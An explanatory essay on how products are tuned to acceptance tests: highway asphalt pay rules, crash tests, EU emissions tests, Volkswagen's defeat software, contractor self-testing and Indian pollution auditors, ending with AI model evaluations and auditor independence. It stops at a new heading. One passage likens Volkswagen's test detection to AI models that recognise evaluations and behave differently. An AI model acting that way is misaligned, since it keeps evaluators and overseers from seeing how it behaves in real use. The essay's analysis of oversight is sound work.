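American highway agencies partly pay for quality by degree. The agency estimates the percentage of material within the specified limits (percent within limits, or PWL) and adjusts the contractor's pay to match, instead of just accepting or rejecting a stretch of road. According to *Evaluation of Percent-Within-Limits Specifications* (Trost, 2003), at least 40 state agencies used statistical specifications of this general kind by the early 2000s, and 90% of those paid bonuses for work that was better than specified.

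Trost evaluated the version that the Oklahoma Transportation Authority used on more than $150 million of turnpike paving. It paid 102% of the price for material at 100 PWL, 100% at 90 PWL and 60% at 50 PWL. For simplicity, the following example joins these points with straight lines.

Oklahoma, for example, allowed the share of air pockets in asphalt to differ from the mix design by up to 2.5 percentage points. If the design calls for 4.0% air, the limits are 1.5% and 6.5%. An inspector might take four random samples from one lot of pavement and measure 4.4%, 5.2%, 6.0% and 6.4%. All four are within the limits, so a simple pass/fail rule would accept the lot at full price.

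The PWL method also uses the average, 5.5%, and the standard deviation, 0.887. The distance from the average to the upper limit, measured in standard deviations, is

$$Q = \frac{6.5-5.5}{0.887} = 1.13$$

Agencies convert *Q* into a percentage with tables that assume a bell-shaped distribution. With four tests, the conversion is 50 + 33.3*Q*, capped at 100, which gives 87.6%. The lower limit is too far away to matter, so the estimate is 87.6 PWL. The contractor is paid 97.6% of the contract price and loses $2,400 on a $100,000 lot.

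If the contractor lowers the average to 5.0% with the same spread, *Q* rises to 1.69, the estimated PWL reaches 100, and the contractor earns $102,000 for the lot. Lowering the average further, to the 4.0% in the design, earns nothing more, so PWL gives a contractor a reason to move away from the limit but not necessarily to hit the target.

This seems to have happened in Oklahoma. Trost found that the contractors easily achieved the required quality, yet many of their processes stayed near the outer limits. Trost recommended a measure of spread that accounts for distance from the target, much as Taguchi's formula does. One such measure is the standard deviation around the target instead of around the contractor's own average. The lot that averages 5.0% would then fall to about 84 PWL and earn roughly $94,000, while a lot that averages 4.0% would still earn $102,000.

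Oklahoma also combined several measurements into one payment, so strong results on some could offset a weak result on another. For asphalt, air pockets counted for 30%, density for 30%, asphalt content for 30% and the mix of stone sizes for 10%. If the lot that earned 97.6% for air pockets had earned 102% for everything else, its overall payment would have been 100.7%.

### Did it make better roads?

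In Trost's study, 127 of 161 lots earned more than full pay. Like a high pass rate, these bonuses don't show whether the specifications raised quality, because the contractors may have built good roads all along. Trost says quality did rise because of the specifications, citing reports from the authority's on-site representatives that contractors paid more attention to quality and did better work overall. The representatives watched the work every day and may well have noticed such a change, but they also knew about the new specification and may have expected it to help.

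Washington State has paid for asphalt in this way since 1989. Its target was 95 PWL, but contractors consistently produced material near 90, according to *A Quantification and Evaluation of WSDOT's Hot-Mix Asphalt Concrete Statistical Acceptance Specification* (Muench and Mahoney, 2001). A contractor who reached 95 could expect more than full pay. But if pay is already close to 100% at 90 PWL, a contractor may not think the last five points are worth the cost, which could explain the shortfall. If so, the standard in practice was the quality at which contractors were content with their pay, rather than the specification's target.

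Muench and Mahoney argue that acceptance plans only monitor a process and that nobody should use them to improve quality. This is close to Deming's view of inspection, but it seems too strong for a plan that changes a contractor's pay. In the Oklahoma example, moving the average by half a percentage point is worth $4,400 per lot. Whether that justifies the change depends on its cost, which cannot be worked out from the pay formula.

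### Small samples and unlucky contractors

A PWL estimate from a few tests is very uncertain. Suppose a lot's values follow a bell curve, only the upper limit matters, and exactly 90% of the material is below it, so the contractor deserves 100% of the price. With four tests, the estimate has a 46% chance of coming out at 100 PWL, which earns the full bonus, and a 23% chance of coming out at 80 or lower, which costs the contractor at least a tenth of its pay.

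These errors lower the contractor's average pay, because the bonus for a lucky sample is at most 2%, while the deduction for an unlucky one can be far larger. Under the straight-line schedule, the contractor would receive only about 96% of the price on average, and has to do better than 90 PWL to expect full pay. An agency might welcome the extra effort, but contractors may also raise their bids to cover the risk. Washington's schedule erred in the other direction, since average pay at the target quality was above 100%.

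Running 20 tests instead of four would lower the chance that this contractor loses a tenth of its pay from 23% to about 4%, but someone has to cut the extra samples out of the road and test them. PWL gets more information from each test than a pass/fail count does because it uses the measured value, but it assumes those values follow a bell curve. Trost found some departures from the curve in Oklahoma but no sign that they had distorted the estimates much.

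Trost worried more about the tests themselves, calling their precision "marginal at best" across the industry. Measurement error adds to the spread of the results, so it tends to lower the estimated PWL of a good lot even when the tests are right on average. A contractor can then lose money because a laboratory is imprecise, and can recover only part of it by paving better. Trost recommended more precise equipment, regular checks for bias between the agency's tests and the contractor's, and using the contractor's results where they prove unbiased.

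Agencies also have to avoid counting the same thing twice when they set pay. Muench and Mahoney give the example of a poor mix of stone sizes, which can also leave the wrong amount of space between the stones. If the agency bases pay on both measurements, it can deduct twice for one fault or give two bonuses for one improvement. The agency can't wait 15 years to see how a road wears before paying for it, so it has to choose measurements that predict wear. A contractor who improves density to earn more will build a longer-lasting road only if density does predict wear.

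## Why can a product pass its test and perform differently in use?

Like the density tests for roads, any acceptance test is useful only if its results predict performance in use. The prediction can fail for three main reasons:

- The test covers fewer conditions than use does, so producers have little reason to work on the rest.
- The producer tunes the product, or the way it prepares the product, to the conditions of the test.
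- The product detects the test and behaves differently while it lasts.

A narrow test can give an accurate result for what it measures. Tuning the product to the test inflates the result even for the property that the tester wanted to measure. If the product detects the test, the result describes behaviour that customers may almost never get.

### A crash test on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, crashes new vehicles and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. No law requires a good rating, but carmakers need high ratings to win the institute's Top Safety Pick awards. By 2012 almost every model did well in a test in which 40% of the vehicle's width hits a barrier, yet drivers were still dying in crashes involving only a front corner. IIHS therefore added a small-overlap test, in which 25% of the width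 hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. At first only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

The barrier struck the driver's side. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then rated good. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes what happened when engineers crashed seven small SUVs, all rated good for the driver, on the passenger's side:

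| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) attribute the different ratings mainly to this kind of intrusion.

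There is evidence of one-sided strengthening in four of the seven vehicles. With their bumper covers removed, the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side only. The other three vehicles had similar structures on both sides. One of them, the Encore, missed a good rating because of its airbags.

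IIHS had encouraged automakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. This was reasonable, since every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

A spot check supports the view that makers were responding to the test. IIHS also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Becky Mueller, who led the research, pointed out that makers sell many models worldwide, and that testers in right-hand-drive countries run the 40% test on the side where an American passenger sits. Nobody else ran the small-overlap test, so the passenger's side was not normally tested for that type of crash, in which the RAV4 failed to protect its passenger.

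The driver-side test did not necessarily make passengers less safe. The 2013 RAV4 had rated poor for the driver. Toyota greatly improved the driver's side within two years and may have left the passenger's side unchanged.

### Testing the other side, and the other truck

IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. In the first group, 10 of 13 midsize cars rated good and none had a marginal or poor structure, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). This is weak evidence of improvement, because the vehicles tested earlier were small SUVs. The RAV4 is more useful evidence, because Toyota redesigned it for 2019 and IIHS's *2020 Toyota RAV4* gives the new version a good rating on both sides. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested rated good on both sides.

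Ford's F-150 pickup provides a cleaner comparison. IIHS usually tests only a vehicle's best-selling body style, which for large pickups was the crew cab. Ford had added parts to the front frame of the 2015 crew cab but not to that of the extended cab, which made up 43% of 2013-model pickups. IIHS (2015) tested both, and the crew cab rated good while the extended cab rated marginal overall and poor for structure. The crash pushed the extended cab's brake pedals and the panel beneath the driver's feet back 10–13 inches (25–33 cm).

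After that result, IIHS decided to test the two most popular versions of each large pickup. Ford added the missing parts to the extended cab for 2016. In the new test, the same areas moved only 7–12 cm and the rating rose to good, according to IIHS's *2016 Ford F-150*. The truck was otherwise much the same, so testing more versions almost certainly led to a better product.

The evidence on deaths covers only drivers. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% was not statistically significant. A maker who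 improved a vehicle from acceptable to good may therefore have done little to lower drivers' risk of dying in real crashes.

The 12% is an average over all frontal crashes, because federal databases don't identify small-overlap ones. Small-overlap crashes had made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of vehicles with good ratings in the older test. If the whole benefit came from these crashes, the risk of death in them would be roughly half as high. But good-rated vehicles are often newer designs and may be safer for other reasons. IIHS did not produce a similar estimate for passengers, partly because the passenger seat is often empty. The structural changes probably protect passengers too, but nobody has shown by how much.

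### European fuel economy, in the laboratory and on the road

European carmakers have had to meet limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of their new cars since the EU adopted standards in 2009. A car emits CO2 in proportion to the fuel it burns, so these are in effect fuel-economy limits. The official figures come from a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds.

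The gap is the percentage by which a car's emissions on the road exceed its official figure. The table covers petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that don't plug in. Most of the figures come from *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. The 2009 gap is calculated from emissions in an earlier report (ICCT, 2024).

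| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Source of road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' reports | 4% |
| 2009 | Old | Drivers' reports | 18% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' reports | about 37% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' reports | about 8% |
| 2022 | New | Drivers' reports | 14% |
| 2021 | New | On-board meters | 18% |
| 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19% |

The gap between cars' test results and their performance on the road grew by 33 percentage points from 2001 to 2016, while the test stayed much the same. An unrealistic test alone would produce a fairly steady gap, so the cars, or the way makers prepared them for the test, must have changed. Driving habits may also have changed, but hardly enough to explain the whole increase. The old procedure had loose rules for conditions such as tyre pressure, temperature and battery charge. The car also stood still for about a quarter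 of the test, which improved the results of cars whose engines switch off at a stop.

The gap between official and on-road emissions had already reached 18% before the 2009 standards, when carmakers had a voluntary CO2 target and several countries taxed cars by their official emissions. The standards gave carmakers another reason to tune cars to the test. Between 2009 and 2022, the average official figure for combustion and hybrid cars fell by 28 grams per kilometre on the old test's scale, but emissions on the road fell by only 10, roughly a third as much. Even that reduction may not be due to the standards, although without them emissions might have risen as cars got heavier.

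### Who gained from the tuning

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, argue that car buyers gained on balance when manufacturers tuned cars to the test, even though buyers paid for more fuel than the label had led them to expect. Tuning a car to the test is cheaper than making it burn less fuel, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. In the paper's simulations, the lower prices outweigh the harm from misleading labels over a wide range of assumptions, even if the labels fool buyers completely.

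A misleading label costs a buyer money only if it changes which car they choose, and then only the difference in value between the two cars. If every maker understates fuel use by a similar percentage, the ranking of cars by fuel use stays correct. In a brief on an earlier version of the work, Reynaert and Sallee put the loss from bad choices at about a tenth of the price effect under a significant range of assumptions.

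This result covers only buyers, but the limits were meant to cut emissions, and people harmed by climate change don't get the discount on the car. Díaz and colleagues also note that governments lose revenue when they tax cars by official CO2. Reynaert and Sallee add in their brief that a policy of this kind roughly triples what a single firm gains from gaming when its rivals are honest, so a carmaker that wanted to be honest would have faced more pressure to join in.

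### A more realistic test, and much the same cars

From 2017 the EU phased in a new test procedure, the WLTP, with a longer and faster drive and tighter rules on preparing the car. The gap between official and real-world fuel consumption fell from about 37% to about 8%, but most of that fall came from the change of test. Under the conversion the ICCT used for 2022, the WLTP gives a figure about 21% higher for the same car. A car that was 37% over its official figure under the old test would therefore be only about 13% over under the new one while burning the same amount of fuel. The EU also rescaled each maker's target to match, so the more realistic test did not by itself make the limit stricter.

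The gap then started to grow again, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Earlier ICCT studies of drivers' reports found that the gap rose from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, while Díaz and colleagues more recently calculated a gap of only 11–12% for 2021–23.

Better data come from the fuel meters that new cars have had to carry since 2021, which the European Commission uses to monitor emissions on the road. In its first report, in March 2024, the Commission found that petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more CO2 than their official figures and diesels 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The sample covered 617,194 cars, or 7.2% of the year's registrations, CarExpert reported. Díaz and colleagues used readings from about 8 million cars registered in 2021–23 and got the lower figures in the table.

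The gap between official and road emissions is much larger for plug-in hybrids. Their emissions on the road exceeded the official figure by 265% for cars registered in 2021 and by 401% for those registered in 2023. The main reason is that the test procedure assumes owners drive on the battery much more than they do. Engine tuning has little to do with it. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the procedure assumes 80% electric driving, the official figure is 30 grams. An owner who drives electrically only 20% of the time will emit 120 grams, four times as much, even if the laboratory measured the engine perfectly.

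The European Environment Agency (2026) says the newest readings, which it published in September, cover about 9 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024. In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the environmental campaign group T&E calculates from these readings that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emit 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in official tests. Conventional combustion cars emit 169. The EU plans to make the assumption about electric driving more realistic in 2027, and carmakers were lobbying against the change.

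Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions fell by 28% and estimated road emissions by 15%. Excluding fully electric cars, they fell by 16% and 1%. The new test therefore gave buyers and regulators more accurate figures, but there is almost no sign that it made combustion-engine cars cleaner. Nearly all of the real improvement came from sales of electric cars, which emit no tailpipe CO2 in the laboratory or on the road. The CO2 limits, along with subsidies, probably helped bring those cars to market.

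### Volkswagen's diesels

Limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, led to deliberate cheating. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation fitted portable emissions meters to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The two Volkswagens had met the NOx limit in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet it in ordinary driving.

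Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory emissions test from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure, and ran the pollution controls fully only during a test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what the software did in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesels. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

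Other makers' diesels also polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory, often without software to detect the test. Germany's environment agency estimated in 2017 that diesels built to Euro 6, then the EU's latest standard, emitted an average of 507 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, more than six times the limit of 80.

The EU had been preparing an on-road test before the scandal, and new models had to pass one from September 2017. The test allowed emissions of 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first and about 1.4 times later. By 2019 the German agency's estimate of emissions from diesels that had passed the on-road test was below the laboratory limit. That limit was still 80 milligrams, so a stricter limit can't explain the fall. Fear of prosecution and bad publicity probably contributed, but makers also had to fit controls that worked outside the laboratory to sell the cars. This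 is the largest improvement in use to follow from a wider test in any of these cases.

### Are wider tests the answer?

These failures are arguably a reason to improve the tests rather than abandon limits. With both the F-150 and the diesels, the tester kept the standard but covered more of what customers buy or do, and the product improved. Even the one-sided crash test helped drivers, and none of these cases suggests that people would have been safer or breathed cleaner air without a limit.

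A wider test makes producers do more only if some products that used to pass would now fail. IIHS withheld its top award from cars that protected the passenger poorly. When the EU adopted a more realistic CO2 test, it adjusted its targets to the new scale, and combustion cars hardly changed.

Testers also tend to widen a test only after someone notices a problem. The first passenger-side ratings came five years after the first driver-side ratings, and the Forester kept its marginal design through the 2018 model year. Extra tests cost money too. For the passenger's side, IIHS accepts makers' own crash data and video for vehicles that already protect the driver well, and audits some of the results.

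Testing more driving conditions would not by itself have stopped Volkswagen from cheating, because engineers could have programmed the software to recognise a longer laboratory test too. The on-road test worked because it closely resembled ordinary driving, so the software had fewer signs of a test to detect. The same problem arises with AI models that recognise evaluations, even though no engineer has programmed them to.

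Regulators can avoid much of this problem by measuring how products perform in use. EU law already requires national authorities to check the official CO2 values of cars in service. A Swedish authority found a discrepancy of 6 grams per kilometre, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1907* (2026) applied that discrepancy to the maker's affected cars registered in 2024. The Commission must also assess whether it could use the fuel meters to adjust each maker's results from 2030 if the gap grows. Díaz and colleagues want such an adjustment as early as 2027.

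Carmakers could fairly object that they would then be held responsible for owners who never plug in. But they choose the battery's range and how quickly it charges, and an average over thousands of cars doesn't depend much on any one driver. A more serious limitation is that the readings arrive after the cars are on the road. A CO2 target can still be corrected at that point, but data from real crashes would come too late to protect the extended-cab drivers in those crashes.

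## Does it matter who runs the test?

Producers often run acceptance tests themselves. Some carmakers send IIHS their own crash data, and many American road builders test their own asphalt. This lets them improve the results without improving the product. An outside tester who depends on the producer for work may be tempted to help. The best evidence comes from road building, where contractors and state agencies test the same material, and from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India.

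### One batch of asphalt, two laboratories

American state highway agencies cut their testing staff in the 1990s. Since 1995, federal rules have let them accept a road based on the contractor's test results if the state validates those results with its own tests. The Federal Highway Administration's *Use of Contractor Test Results in the Acceptance Decision* (2004) explains how to compare the two sets of results.

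A technician makes a split sample by dividing some asphalt in two, and the state and the contractor each test one half. Both halves are the same material, so any difference in the results comes from the testing. With independent samples, the state and the contractor each collect their own asphalt, so the results also reflect variation in the material and in how each side samples it. States must use independent samples to validate a contractor's results, and they use split samples mainly to check equipment and procedures.

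The state then compares how much the two sets of results vary. It divides one variance (the squared standard deviation) by the other:

$$F = \frac{s^2_{\text{state}}}{s^2_{\text{contractor}}}$$

If both sides measure the same material equally well, *F* should be close to 1, and an F-test checks whether it is further from 1 than chance would explain. A t-test checks the difference between the two averages in the same way. For split samples, a paired t-test checks whether the average difference between the halves is zero. The state needs to compare the variances as well as the averages, because a contractor's results can be right on average but suspiciously uniform. Uniform results earn the contractor more money if the state pays by percentage within limits.

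Parker and Turochy (2006), in *Using Contractor-Performed Tests in Quality Assurance*, made these comparisons for asphalt in six states as part of a national highway research programme. *Comparisons of Contractor-Performed and State DOT-Performed Tests*, the chapter with the study's data, includes these results for Georgia in 2003:

| Property | Type of sample | State's variance | Contractors' variance |
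|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt content | Split (1,135 pairs) | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| Asphalt content | Independent | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Share of stones passing a half-inch sieve | Split (1,067 pairs) | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Share of stones passing a half-inch sieve | Independent | 6.8 | 5.6 |

All four differences were significant at the 1% level. On independent samples, the state's results varied significantly more for seven of the nine properties, but none of the nine averages differed significantly.

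The other states mostly showed the same pattern. Contractors' results varied less, and where the averages differed, the contractors' were usually closer to the specification. In Florida, however, the share of air pockets was closer to the target in the state's independent samples than in the contractors' samples. In New Mexico, where data came from only three projects, the two sides' results were similar.

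These differences are large enough to affect acceptance. Kansas sets a minimum density for finished asphalt. The state's measurements averaged 1.43 percentage points above the minimum, with a variance of 3.02, while the contractors' averaged 1.64 points above it, with a variance of 1.67. If the values follow a bell curve, 20.5% of the material was below the minimum according to the state's measurements and 10.2% according to the contractors'. About two-thirds of that gap comes from the smaller spread in the contractors' results, and the rest from their higher average.

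### Practice or manipulation?

One innocent explanation is that contractors run between two and 20 times as many tests as the states do, so their technicians may have had more practice. Another is that the two sides often test at different times after sampling. The Georgia data give this some support, because the state's results varied more on the split samples than on the samples it collected independently. Contractors' results showed a much smaller increase in variability, so something about the way the state handled its half of each split sample may have added noise.

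But lack of skill is not an obvious explanation, since the states generally require the same qualifications from their own technicians and the contractors'. In many of Georgia's split samples, the state also found a large deviation from the target in one half while the contractor found a small one in the other. Parker and Turochy call these cases potentially troublesome, because large deviations put acceptance at risk.

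Selective retesting would produce this pattern. Suppose results follow a bell curve centred on the target, and a technician repeats any test whose result falls in the most extreme sixth until the result is no longer extreme. The average stays the same, but the variance halves. The variances of the two sides differ by about that much in the split samples for asphalt content.

Parker and Turochy also sent a questionnaire to about 500 certified asphalt technicians, and 143 replied. Of the 135 who answered the question about pressure, 88 had felt pressure to produce more favourable results or to retest. Two of the six state employees who answered had felt this pressure. The technicians rated the difficulty of manipulating a result at 1.27 on average, on a scale from 1 (easy) to 5 (difficult). This is weak evidence of actual cheating, because most of the technicians did not reply, those with a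 complaint may have been more likely to reply, and Parker and Turochy did not ask whether anyone had given in to the pressure.

Parker and Turochy concluded that states should use only their own tests to accept asphalt. They found no comparable problem with concrete, but had much less data on it. The National Academies' *Procedures and Guidelines for Validating Contractor Test Data* (2020) says their findings were controversial in the industry. It also says that federal investigators have found fraud or misconduct involving contractors' test data on several construction projects.

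The usual checks are too weak to show reliably whether a contractor has manipulated its test results on a single job. The National Academies describe a simulation by Wani and Gharaibeh in which the state ran five tests and the contractor ran 20. If the contractor cut the standard deviation of its reported results in half, the state had only a 60% chance of noticing. In the most extreme case, a contractor who deserved 87% of the price could collect 100% without detection. Pooling results from several consecutive lots makes manipulation easier to detect, but pooling a whole state's results can hide a few bad lots among many good ones.

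The road data show that the two sides report different quality. They don't show whether roads wear out sooner when contractors do the testing, or whether contractors would build better roads if someone else did. The Indian trial measured both the reports and what producers did in response.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, high-polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Among other safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the necessary measurements for a typical textile plant would have cost an auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were probably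 not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for comparison. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
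- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which allowed a comparison with the auditors' ordinary reports. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported 93% of those plants within the legal limit, while the engineers found only 41% within it. Auditors reported 73% of plants just inside the limit, at 75–100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings.

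Manufacturers did design refrigerators to fall at the Energy Star line, whereas most of the bunching in Gujarat appeared only in auditors' reports and not in the plants' actual pollution. Auditors reported some very clean plants as barely compliant, perhaps because inventing a plausible number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

The new system removed most of the false reports. The table combines air and water pollutants, using the study's estimates:

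| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

The change can't be due to more honest people signing up for the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the whole trial, they found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the new system, where the firm's pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

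### Cleaner plants under the same limit

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at the plants and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen waste water would take from a river, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191.

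Both groups faced the same legal limit, and plants were randomly assigned to the new system. The difference therefore can't come from a stricter threshold or from cleaner plants choosing to take part. It comes almost entirely from incentives, and shows that more honest measurement can change what producers do.

Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest report was much more likely to bring them severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over it by a factor of ten or more.

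The size of the effect depends heavily on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations and was only just significant. They argue for keeping the extreme readings because the plants they came from had long records of violations and other very high samples. The direction of the effect seems fairly certain, but its size is less certain.

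The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Random assignment and repeat readings were probably both necessary, because a plant could still have bribed an assigned auditor whose readings weren't checked, and auditors known for leniency would still have attracted more work if plants could choose them.

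Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects could fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

### Who tests AI models

AI developers run many of the safety tests on their own models. Outside evaluators add specialist knowledge and look for problems the developer may have missed, such as an ability to help with a biological attack or a tendency to lie. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, reports that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work.

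Developers largely set the terms of outside evaluations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit that time, then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. As with short reliability tests of weapons, a clean result after four days is fairly weak evidence, even if the tester is honest.

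Evaluators also report conflicts of interest. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their models. But it has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a building with some of their staff, and some of the people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. An AI evaluator who annoys a developer could lose access to its next model, much as a Gujarat auditor who reported too much pollution could lose a fee.

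In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. That access could solve the problem of four-day tests. But Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so it has more to lose from a falling-out than an evaluator who only tests models.

None of this shows that an AI evaluator has falsified or softened a result. METR and SecureBio disclosed these problems themselves. But nobody has repeated a random sample of AI evaluations, as the engineers did with their readings, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the reports are.

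### The auditors promised for the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor or evaluator assess it too, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

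In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before it has settled the standards that the auditor would check.

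Compared with the two systems in Gujarat, the Accord looks more like the old one:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Chance | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | No central fund |
| Does anyone repeat the tests? | Rarely | Yes, 20% of readings | Not required |
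| Who receives the report? | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for a bad result | Fine or closure | Fine or closure | None specified |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The lack of a penalty may matter as much as the choice of auditor. Gujarat's plants cut pollution because the regulator could use an honest report against them. An AI company's board can delay a release or order more safety work after a bad report, but the Accord does not require it to. Publishing the auditors' findings might put some pressure on the companies to act, as the threat of publication seems to have done for chicken plants.

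A public body could copy the Gujarat reform more closely by assigning evaluators from an approved list, paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. This would be harder than auditing factories. There are few qualified evaluators, and many have worked with the companies or know people there. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Two teams of AI evaluators might also honestly reach different conclusions because they used different methods, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. Repeating the same tests on the same version of a model would still help catch invented or selectively reported results.

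The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported that no such laws existed, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. But in July 2026 Illinois had enacted part of what Kokotajlo wants, when it became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

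A legal duty improves on the Accord because a developer can't drop the audit when it becomes inconvenient. But an auditor might check only whether the company followed its own procedures, without testing its models. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and annual before the reform, and auditors still wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit. How much the Illinois audits reveal will probably depend on who picks and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone checks their work.

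## Have release gates changed what AI developers release?

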